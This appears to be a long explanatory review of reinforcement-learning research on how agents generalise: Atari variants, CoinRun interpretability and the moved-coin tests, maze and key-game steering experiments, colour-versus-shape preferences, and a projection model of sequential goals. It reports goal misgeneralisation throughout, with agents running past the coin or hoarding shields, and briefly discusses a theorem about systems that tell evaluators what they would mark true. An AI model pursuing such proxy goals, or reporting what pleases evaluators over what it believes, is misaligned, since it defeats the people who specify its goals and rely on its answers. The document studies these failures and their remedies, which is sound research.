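One remedy is to train on variants as well. Delfosse and colleagues had already tried this with C51 and PPO in 2024, and they concluded that HackAtari can make agents more robust. But stopped cars are no longer new to an agent that has trained with them, so the test then has to use variants left out of training. KataGo likewise had to face new attackers after it had practised on circular groups.

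*JAXtari* makes such training much faster, because an agent can complete 100 million steps of a game in under an hour on one graphics processor. It proposes randomly varying the rules and graphics during training, but does not test whether this closes the gap. Its PPO agents, trained on 15 original games, scored lower on most variants, including simplified ones.

Another approach is to give the agent better relations. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes every object by its position relative to the player. If an object is at p and the player at q, the agent receives p − q. Shifting the whole scene by b doesn't change this input, since (p + b) − (q + b) = p − q. An agent that has learned to collect a cauldron five pixels to its right can therefore do so anywhere on the screen.

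They trained agents on the original games, then shifted the scene in one test and used ten HackAtari variants in another:

| Input | Network | Loss when the scene shifts | Loss on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 88% | 7% |
| Screen positions | Simple | 44% | 62% |
| Relative positions | Simple | 5% | 7% |
| Screen positions | Transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Relative positions | Transformer | 1% | 4% |

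Relative positions clearly help agents that receive objects, but the 4% loss doesn't mean that the gap with people has closed, because the pixel agent lost only 7% on these variants. Only the Frostbite variant also appeared in the human study. The Pong variant removes the opponent from the list of objects but leaves it on the screen, so it doesn't affect a pixel agent. Derstroff and colleagues also average only the middle half of the results, so failing completely in two of the ten games might not change the average.

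Each of these agents learned a single game from scratch. *JAXtari* suggests also testing models that have learned from text and images, whose general knowledge might already include the fact that a stopped car is safe to pass.

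## CoinRun: naming a network's features and moving the coin

The simplified Atari games showed that agents relied on shortcuts, but scores alone could not show what their networks had detected. One group of researchers looked inside the network of an agent that plays the game CoinRun and named what it responds to. Another group later changed the game's levels to find out what such agents pursue. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

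CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to run and jump past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits to reach a single coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. A program generates each level, so an agent trained on many levels can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The program varies the layout and the obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the end.

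### Finding the features

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network on about two billion steps of the game. Its input at each step is one small picture and it has no memory, so the game draws the agent's speed as two grey squares in a corner. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which estimates the agent's chance of collecting the coin, with a small discount for delay.

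The researchers worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because they found it much harder to interpret features in the others. They first calculated how much each activation in this layer contributes to the value. The obvious way is to multiply the activation by the slope of the value at that point, but this can go wrong. Suppose the value rises by 0.2 as an activation grows from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the slope is 0, so the product is 0, although the activation has raised the value by 0.2. The method of integrated gradients uses the average slope on the way up from zero instead:

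contribution = activation × average slope as all activations grow from 0 to their actual size

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.1, which gives the correct contribution of 0.2. The contributions from the whole layer add up to the difference between the actual value and the value the network would give if all these activations were zero.

At each point of the picture, the layer has 32 activations, each with a contribution. The researchers collected these lists of 32 contributions from a few thousand pictures. Because contributions can be negative, they separated the positive and negative parts before applying non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every list as a sum of a few fixed patterns with weights of zero or more. To name a pattern, they looked at the patches of the game that activated it most. When they allowed only four patterns, they named them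 "buzzsaw", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right".

Like a sparse autoencoder, this method finds features without labels, and people then name them. But because it factorises contributions rather than activations, it favours features that affect the value.

With these features, the researchers could replay a game and see what had changed the value at each step. The network sometimes misidentified objects. In one game, it misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98%. In another, it misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw, and the value dropped from 94% to 85%. Both errors lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

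In the lost levels that Hilton and colleagues analysed, the agent failed for other reasons, often because the network has no memory. In one level, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in the air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was going to land dropped out of view. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

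### Blinding the agent to one hazard

To test the names, Hilton and colleagues removed one feature at a time. They deleted the component of the activations along the feature's direction and built this change into the weights, so it applied at every step of every level. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
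|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The effects of removing each feature are good evidence that the agent uses both as their names suggest. Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures much as they were, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to do. Removing the feature for enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can turn round, so some of these had probably been moving left when the agent should have reacted.

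The last row shows that the names don't cover everything the network detects. An agent that really can't see buzzsaws fails 32% of levels because of them, so the edit produced only about 40% of the full effect. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Hilton and colleagues report edits for these two hazards only. They did not remove the coin feature.

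### Do clear features need varied levels?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in networks trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at that level. A network that sees buzzsaws in thousands of different places does best by learning to recognise a buzzsaw. If it sees only a few levels, it can memorise them, and the features it learns needn't correspond to anything people have a name for.

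The hypothesis would also explain why only the third layer was easy to interpret. This layer detects objects, and CoinRun varies their positions. The earlier and later layers were hard to interpret. They presumably deal with visual textures and rules, and the game has few textures and simple rules.

To test the idea, the researchers trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, from 100 levels to 100,000. Two of them then judged what share of each network's features was interpretable, without being told the number of levels. The table gives averages calculated from their published figures:

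| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training scores did not reveal these differences. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The network's features picked out irrelevant background objects.

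The trend is clear, but the individual judgements are not very reliable. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also guess the number of levels from how smooth the value was, and they stopped once they thought the trend was obvious. Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis highly unproven. The experiment varies only the number of levels, so it can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of better generalisation, since both increased together.

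### Moving the coin

The coin was at the end of every level these networks trained on, so an agent that had learned to go to the coin would behave the same way as one that had just learned to run to the right. To tell the two apart, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place.

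The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin, which is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. They sometimes ran into the coin by accident and otherwise went past it to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels and measured how much of the remaining success was accidental. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that picks at random among running right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Learning to avoid monsters and lava could easily account for the difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

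In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct check with their own agents. They made the coin invisible but left it in the level. The agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they can't have been relying on seeing the coin.

A little variety in the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. Even at 2%, agents ran past the coin to the end about two thirds less often than with no such levels. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end. When it could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, their agents learned to collect it anywhere in new levels. The networks can therefore readily learn to pursue the coin when its position varies in training.

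### What the coin feature had shown

Hilton and colleagues found a feature for coins that raised the network's estimate of success. A reader of their analysis could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the coin. The moved-coin test refutes that conclusion only if the two groups studied comparable agents.

Both groups trained their agents on generated levels with the coin at the end. But Hilton and colleagues used the original version of the game, ten times as many training steps, and a smaller network designed to be easy to interpret. Koch and colleagues used a slightly different version and a more standard network. In principle, Hilton and colleagues' agent might have pursued coins while Koch and colleagues' agent did not.

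The researchers who moved the coin also tested Hilton and colleagues' published network in their levels, and it too ran past the coin to the end. These levels lacked the grey squares that show the agent's speed, so the coin's position was not the only change. But the agent played well enough to reach the end, so general confusion is an unlikely explanation.

So the same network had a coin feature but did not pursue coins. This is less contradictory than it seems, for several reasons.

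First, the contributions describe the value, which the agent doesn't use to choose its actions. The value helps to adjust the policy during training, but in play the agent follows the policy alone. Koch and colleagues showed that the two outputs can favour different things by replacing the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. Their network gave its highest value just before the wall, where the coin usually lies in training, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value had come to reflect being at the wall, while the policy just moved the agent right.

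Second, the coin's contribution to the value is ambiguous if the coin appears only at the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues noticed this when some features' contributions had an unexpected sign. In their example, the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2% for the wall. All three give the same value in every training level, and they can be told apart only when the coin or the wall appears without the other. When Koch and colleagues compared 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, their own network's value was much higher at the end, and the coin made no discernible difference.

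Third, the name "coin" was based on pictures in which coins appear only in the right half of the screen, near the end of a level, so the feature might respond to coins anywhere or only to coins in their usual surroundings. The feature also responded to the grey square that indicates that the agent is running right at full speed.

The evidence was much stronger for the hazards than for the coin. Buzzsaws and enemies appear all over the levels, so the network had to recognise them in many surroundings, and the edits showed that the agent's survival depends on the hazard features. The moved-coin test is also consistent with this, since the agents kept avoiding obstacles. For the coin, the analysis had shown that the network carries information about it and that this information contributes to the value estimate in ordinary levels, but not that the policy uses it.

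Removing the network's coin feature might have revealed the problem without any new levels. If the agent had still succeeded as often, that would have suggested that it didn't need the feature, though the network might also have had a second way of detecting coins, as it did for buzzsaws.

### Two goals that training cannot tell apart

Let R be the intended reward, for getting the coin, and R′ the reward for reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues, following a later version of Koch and colleagues' paper, describe goal misgeneralisation as a policy π for which

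- in training levels: π ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R
- in new levels: π ≈ best policy for R′, but not ≈ best policy for R

If R and R′ are equal at every step of every training level, no learning algorithm can use the rewards to distinguish them. Swapping one for the other would leave every reward unchanged, so the algorithm would produce the same network from the same starting weights and random choices. What the agent learns to pursue then depends on which solution the network and the algorithm are biased towards. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to run right because that is such a simple rule for action.

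This failure can occur even when training rewards distinguish the intended goal from the one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to collect apples for reward while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it from monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of that time, so shields were almost always worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent that overvalued shields had done well enough in short episodes for training to leave the preference in place. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

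A recent theorem extends the argument to AI systems that answer questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) compare a system that reports what it believes with one that gives whatever answer its human evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluators are right about every question in training, both systems get full marks. They differ only on later questions where the evaluators would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem leaves open whether training that also uses a network's activations could do better.

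### Asking a person which goal was meant

Since the training rewards can't settle the matter, any remedy has to bring in something else. Armstrong and colleagues used pictures from the new levels and, in one version, a single answer from a person. They call their method concept extrapolation, meaning that the agent extends a concept learned in training to situations where its old definition no longer settles what to do. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and a co-author work, developed the algorithm. It works in four steps:

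1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and records which situations earn a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with a moved coin, mostly by going right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 steps without receiving any reward.
3. The algorithm compares these pictures with the recorded ones and produces two candidate rewards that both fit the training data. Here, one corresponded to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.
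4. The agent either trains on the average of the two, or shows a person a typical high-scoring picture for each and trains on the one that the person picks. In the second case, this took another 100,000 steps in levels with a moved coin, with the chosen candidate as the only reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
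| Average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

In at least one level where the ordinary agent stayed stuck at the wall, the last agent went back for the coin. This suggests that a person can redirect an agent with very little effort by choosing between two human-understandable concepts.

The method falls short of the solution promised in the paper's title, since the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't give the score of an agent trained with the true reward in such levels, so it is unclear how many of the misses came from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. Unlike the ordinary agent, the best agent had also practised in the kind of level used to test it. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't see how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that mattered, or judge whether it would do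 so in a game where nobody knew the right answer beforehand.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Adding levels with a moved coin works, but the designer has to suspect that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to have a program find such levels. It uses the agent's regret, which for a level θ and a policy π is

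regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ

Suppose that getting the coin is worth 1, that the coin has been moved in 1% of training levels, and that an agent always misses it in those levels but is otherwise perfect. Its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible. Ordinary training maximises the average return but never reaches the exact optimum, so it may well stop at such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version of this. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, then some policy within that shortfall fully pursues the wrong goal.

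Training can instead minimise the largest regret, an aim called minimax regret. The same agent has a regret of 1 in every level with a moved coin, however rare these levels are. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would therefore show it only these levels until it learned to get the coin. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be the best one in every level, so the largest regret can be as low as 0. If an agent's largest regret is at most 0.01, its average regret is also at most 0.01 in any mix of the levels that the adversary can choose from.

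This guarantee assumes an ideal adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions in three small grid worlds, not in CoinRun. In one, a mouse must reach cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so an agent can do well by collecting every key it sees.

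Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals in the first and third worlds, and about 1% in the second. So the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun may not be enough for other tasks. In the first world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest method, whose adversary also edits levels and has access to the best possible return in each, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

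Outside such small worlds, nobody knows the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it from the best result so far. That estimate can be too low. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and it opens one again. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary drops a level that the agent needs. In the world with keys and chests, the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

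The adversary also can't choose levels it can't make. The regret-based methods failed too when no training level separated the two goals and the edits could not create one. If the edits could create such levels, the level-editing method could prevent the failure even when it started with none. For CoinRun, designers would not have to suspect that the agent is running for the wall, but they would need a level editor that can move the coin.

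## Mazes: which features of a goal an agent pursues in new mazes

In CoinRun, moving the coin separated an object from its usual place, but most goals have more than these two features. An agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line might learn to pursue yellow things, lines, the part of the maze where the line usually lies, or some mixture of these. Mazes are convenient for testing which, because an agent at a fork between two objects has to choose one.

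### The mouse and the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later version of the paper in which Koch and colleagues moved the coin, describes a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The researchers trained 15 networks, each with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top-right corner, which ranged from a single square to 15 by 15 squares depending on the network. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

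Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with the 5 by 5 region. In some new mazes the mouse went to the cheese, in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, and in a few it went to neither. Both behaviours had helped in training, because heading for the corner brought the mouse close to the cheese, but only reaching the cheese earned a reward.

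The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. Always guessing that the mouse would go for the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time. It used three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese.

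The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps affects the reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse responds to how close the cheese looks. But cheese that is close in a straight line is usually also only a few steps away, and leaving out either distance lowers the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In 4 of the 12 other networks they checked, straight-line distance had either no effect or the opposite effect.

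### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16 by 16 map of the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected the maps and found 11 channels whose high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

The cheese is visible in the picture, so it is no surprise that its position is readable. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on a related maze network could detect cheese at one particular square almost perfectly, from the first layer onwards. It is harder to tell whether the network uses these 11 channels to decide where to go.

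To test this, Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should not affect the agent's decision when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different one. The channels therefore affect the decision largely but not entirely through the cheese's position.

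A second measure is less favourable. It averages the change in the action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels respond to where the cheese is, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of their effect on this measure remains when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they expected, and point out that the average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

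They also edited the channels directly, setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5 at the point on the map that corresponds to a chosen square. The mouse often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. Unlike the edits in Sokoban, which marked parts of a route, this edit marks only a destination, so the network has to compute the route.

To measure how well this works, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For a direct route of n moves, they multiplied the probabilities of the moves and took the nth root to get a typical probability per move. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The edits steered the mouse towards the target, but not reliably. If each of ten moves had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the direct route only 1.3% of the time, though it might still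 arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest targets. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal. The edits are equally consistent with the channels recording where the cheese is and a later part of the network determining whether the mouse goes there. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze whose cheese was far from the top-right corner, the mouse tended to ignore that position, much as it ignores real cheese there.

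Another of their experiments favours this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector during play made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved as if the maze contained none. Adding the vector had no effect. That makes more sense if the vector represents "there is cheese here", which the network can already detect, than if it measures how strongly the mouse pursues cheese. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

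The mouse's network had channels that tracked its one rewarded object, but an agent with several targets may work differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a master's thesis on Heist, a maze game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. With all the locks removed, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key 93% of the time. Some channels in the first layer detected one particular key, but in later layers all the keys activated the same channels, at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of these later layers sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time.

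According to the thesis, activations in that layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, so adding to them may imitate a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. This doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key 52% of the time. The results come from one game and mostly from one saved copy of a small network.

### Colour or shape?

The 2021 paper also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent generally went to the gem, so it seemed to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

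Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an object in this test is sometimes missing from the agent's input, so the agent can't choose it. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

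They therefore built a simpler version, with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stay visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves. Since an agent steps on the other object by accident about 20% of the time, they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

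Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape would not explain this difference, since neither line is yellow.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how the network receives colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, one for each colour channel:

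| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

A network trained to find a yellow line can detect it from the red pixel values, the green pixel values or both. Suppose it uses only the green values and the background is black. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it can't detect the line, so it goes to the gem and appears to have learned colour. It detects a green line and a yellow gem equally well, so only their shapes can affect its choice. If it goes to the line, it appears to have learned shape. The colour of the line in the test can therefore change which feature the same network appears to have learned.

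If this account is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and found that the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The choice of colour channel therefore explains much of the agents' behaviour, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

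Another experiment is harder to reconcile with this account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible against black in only one colour channel. In that channel, a yellow line and a red gem differ only in shape, so one would expect the agents to choose the line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

Their largest experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the random seed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another learned the training task but did worse than random moves when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. A study of one trained network, such as Mini and colleagues' analysis of the 11 cheese channels, can't show whether that network is typical.

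Designers could add training mazes in which colour and shape conflict, but they would first have to decide whether the red line or the yellow gem should earn the reward. Training on the levels with the highest regret requires the same decision. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who tested that method in mazes with cheese in a corner, assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the intended goal and its stand-in differ.

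### Training on one goal after another

An agent's preferences may also depend on goals it pursued earlier in training. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using objects that combine one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent moves through an 8 by 8 maze and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and -0.1 for every other step.

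They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. This gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents for their first analysis. For the second, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gives no reward, which brought the total to 298.

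Every agent was tested in mazes with two objects to see which it reached first, if either. The tests added green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, none of which had ever been a goal. This made 24 objects and 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair.

Training did not teach these agents how to choose between, say, a blue ring and a green cross, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system for rating chess players. If an agent chooses A over B 64% of the time, and B over C equally often, the scores predict that it chooses A over C 76% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

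The agents' preferences are therefore mostly coherent. But a network that steers towards whatever most strongly activates a single detector would also have coherent preferences, so coherence doesn't show that an agent compares its options or has a goal in any richer sense.

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature to see what each agent had come to prefer. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, although one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, was the least.

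This result differs from that of the yellow-line experiments, where most agents chose a matching colour over a matching shape. The two studies used different networks, objects and colours, and neither establishes a rule for agents in general. Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape in their results to their convolutional network.

The first goal still affected an agent's preferences after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with one trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the preference for the new feature weak. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red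 cross.

### The projection model

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the list of goals in training, without looking at the network. Each feature has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When the maze contains only that object, the agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

so a value of 0 gives 50% and a value of 4 gives 98%. Simulated training raises p, but the model also adds a bonus for uncertainty, with a strength of τ, so that v doesn't grow without limit. The slope of this combined objective as v increases is

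(1 − τv) × p(1 − p)

The slope is positive while v is below 1/τ and zero when v reaches it, so if training runs long enough, the goal's value ends at the target 1/τ. A τ of 0.25 gives a target of 4.

Many combinations of feature values would give the goal a total of 4. For three features, the combinations that do so form a plane, and training moves the current values to the nearest point on it, which mathematicians call a projection. The details depend on a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. In the simplest case, the identity matrix, all features learn equally fast and none affects another. The colour and shape of the goal then share the shortfall equally:

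change in each = (target − goal's current value) / 2

Here is an example with a target of 4, in which the agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red diamond:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on the red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

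At the start of the second stage, the red diamond already has a value of 2 because it is red. That is 2 short of the target, so "red" and "diamond" each gain 1. This is the solution nearest to the starting values, at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Raising "diamond" alone to 2 would move the values a distance of 2.

The last row shows all three effects. "Cross" persists, keeping its value of 2 although the second stage contains no crosses. "Red" strengthens from 2 to 3. "Diamond" is inhibited, reaching only 1 although training on a red diamond from scratch would have given it 2.

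In this example, the agent also ends up valuing the red cross above the red diamond, even though the diamond was its most recent goal. In a maze with both, the model predicts that it reaches the cross first 73% of the time. Reversing the two stages would give "diamond" 2 and "cross" 1, and the agent would prefer the red diamond. If the goals share no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 2 in either order. As the model predicts, the order of training often changed the preferences of Brown and Young's agents when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

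Psychologists call this kind of inhibition blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner theory of conditioning, which explains blocking in the same way.

### How well the model predicts

For the real agents, Brown and Young fitted the saliency matrix to the data instead of using the identity matrix. With a fitted matrix, some features can be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. In the matrix they fitted, training on diamonds also raises the value of circles, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings. All 298 agents share the model's 57 fitted numbers.

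The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is about 1.43 rather than 4. If all values start at zero, the fitted matrix gives "cross" about two thirds of the value of a red cross, but gives "red" slightly more than half the value of a red diamond. This matches the different preferences of the agents trained on these two objects, though the researchers used those agents in the fitting.

The table compares the model with several alternatives. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and 0 would be perfect.

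| How the values are set | Loss |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Full model, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Values for feature pairs added, no cross-feature effects | 0.161 |
| No feature pairs, no cross-feature effects | 0.177 |
| Full model, but using only the last goal | 0.204 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Best value for each feature, fitted to each agent separately | 0.125 |
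| Best value for each object, fitted to each agent separately | 0.092 |

The model predicts poorly when it uses only the last goal, which is good evidence that early goals persist. A stricter test supports this. When Brown and Young fitted the model only on agents trained on a single goal, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals with a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that uses only the last goal. The order of the goals mattered much less overall, since ignoring it raised the loss on the full data by only 0.002.

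All of these agents used one network design and one learning algorithm in one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each combination of goals had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar combinations partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents. It is less convincing for comparisons between single agents, such as the one trained on a red cross and the one trained on a red diamond, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed can reverse a preference. Brown and Young also did not look for the feature values in the networks' activations, so their model predicts what the agents do but does not explain how the networks produce that behaviour.

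### A red cross, or red things and crosses?

"Red cross" is a composite concept, "red AND cross". An agent trained to reach red crosses could learn to value that combination, or to value red things and crosses separately. If the training mazes contain no other objects, the two kinds of agent earn the same reward.

The tests rule out one extreme. An agent that valued only the combination would have no reason to pursue a blue cross or a red ring, but Brown and Young's agents often pursued objects that shared a single feature with their goal. They might still value the combination in addition to its parts. With V for the value of an object, one can check this by computing

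V(red cross) − V(red ring) − V(blue cross) + V(blue ring)

If an object's value is the sum of its features' values, the result is 0. For example, if "red" is worth 3, "cross" is worth 2 and the other features are worth 0, the result is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. If the agent values only the combination of "red" and "cross", at 5, the result is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5.

Brown and Young did not report this quantity, but they tested a version of their model with a separate value for each pair of features, such as "red and cross". It predicted worse than the full model, with a loss of 0.161 against 0.151. Because this version also lacked the cross-feature effects, the comparison does not establish whether the agents value only the individual features.

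The fairer comparison is with the version that has neither feature pairs nor cross-feature effects. Its loss was 0.177, so adding the pairs lowered the loss. But when the researchers left out the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the loss was slightly higher with the pairs (0.086 against 0.082), although the version with pairs identified the preferred object more often (77.3% against 75.3%).

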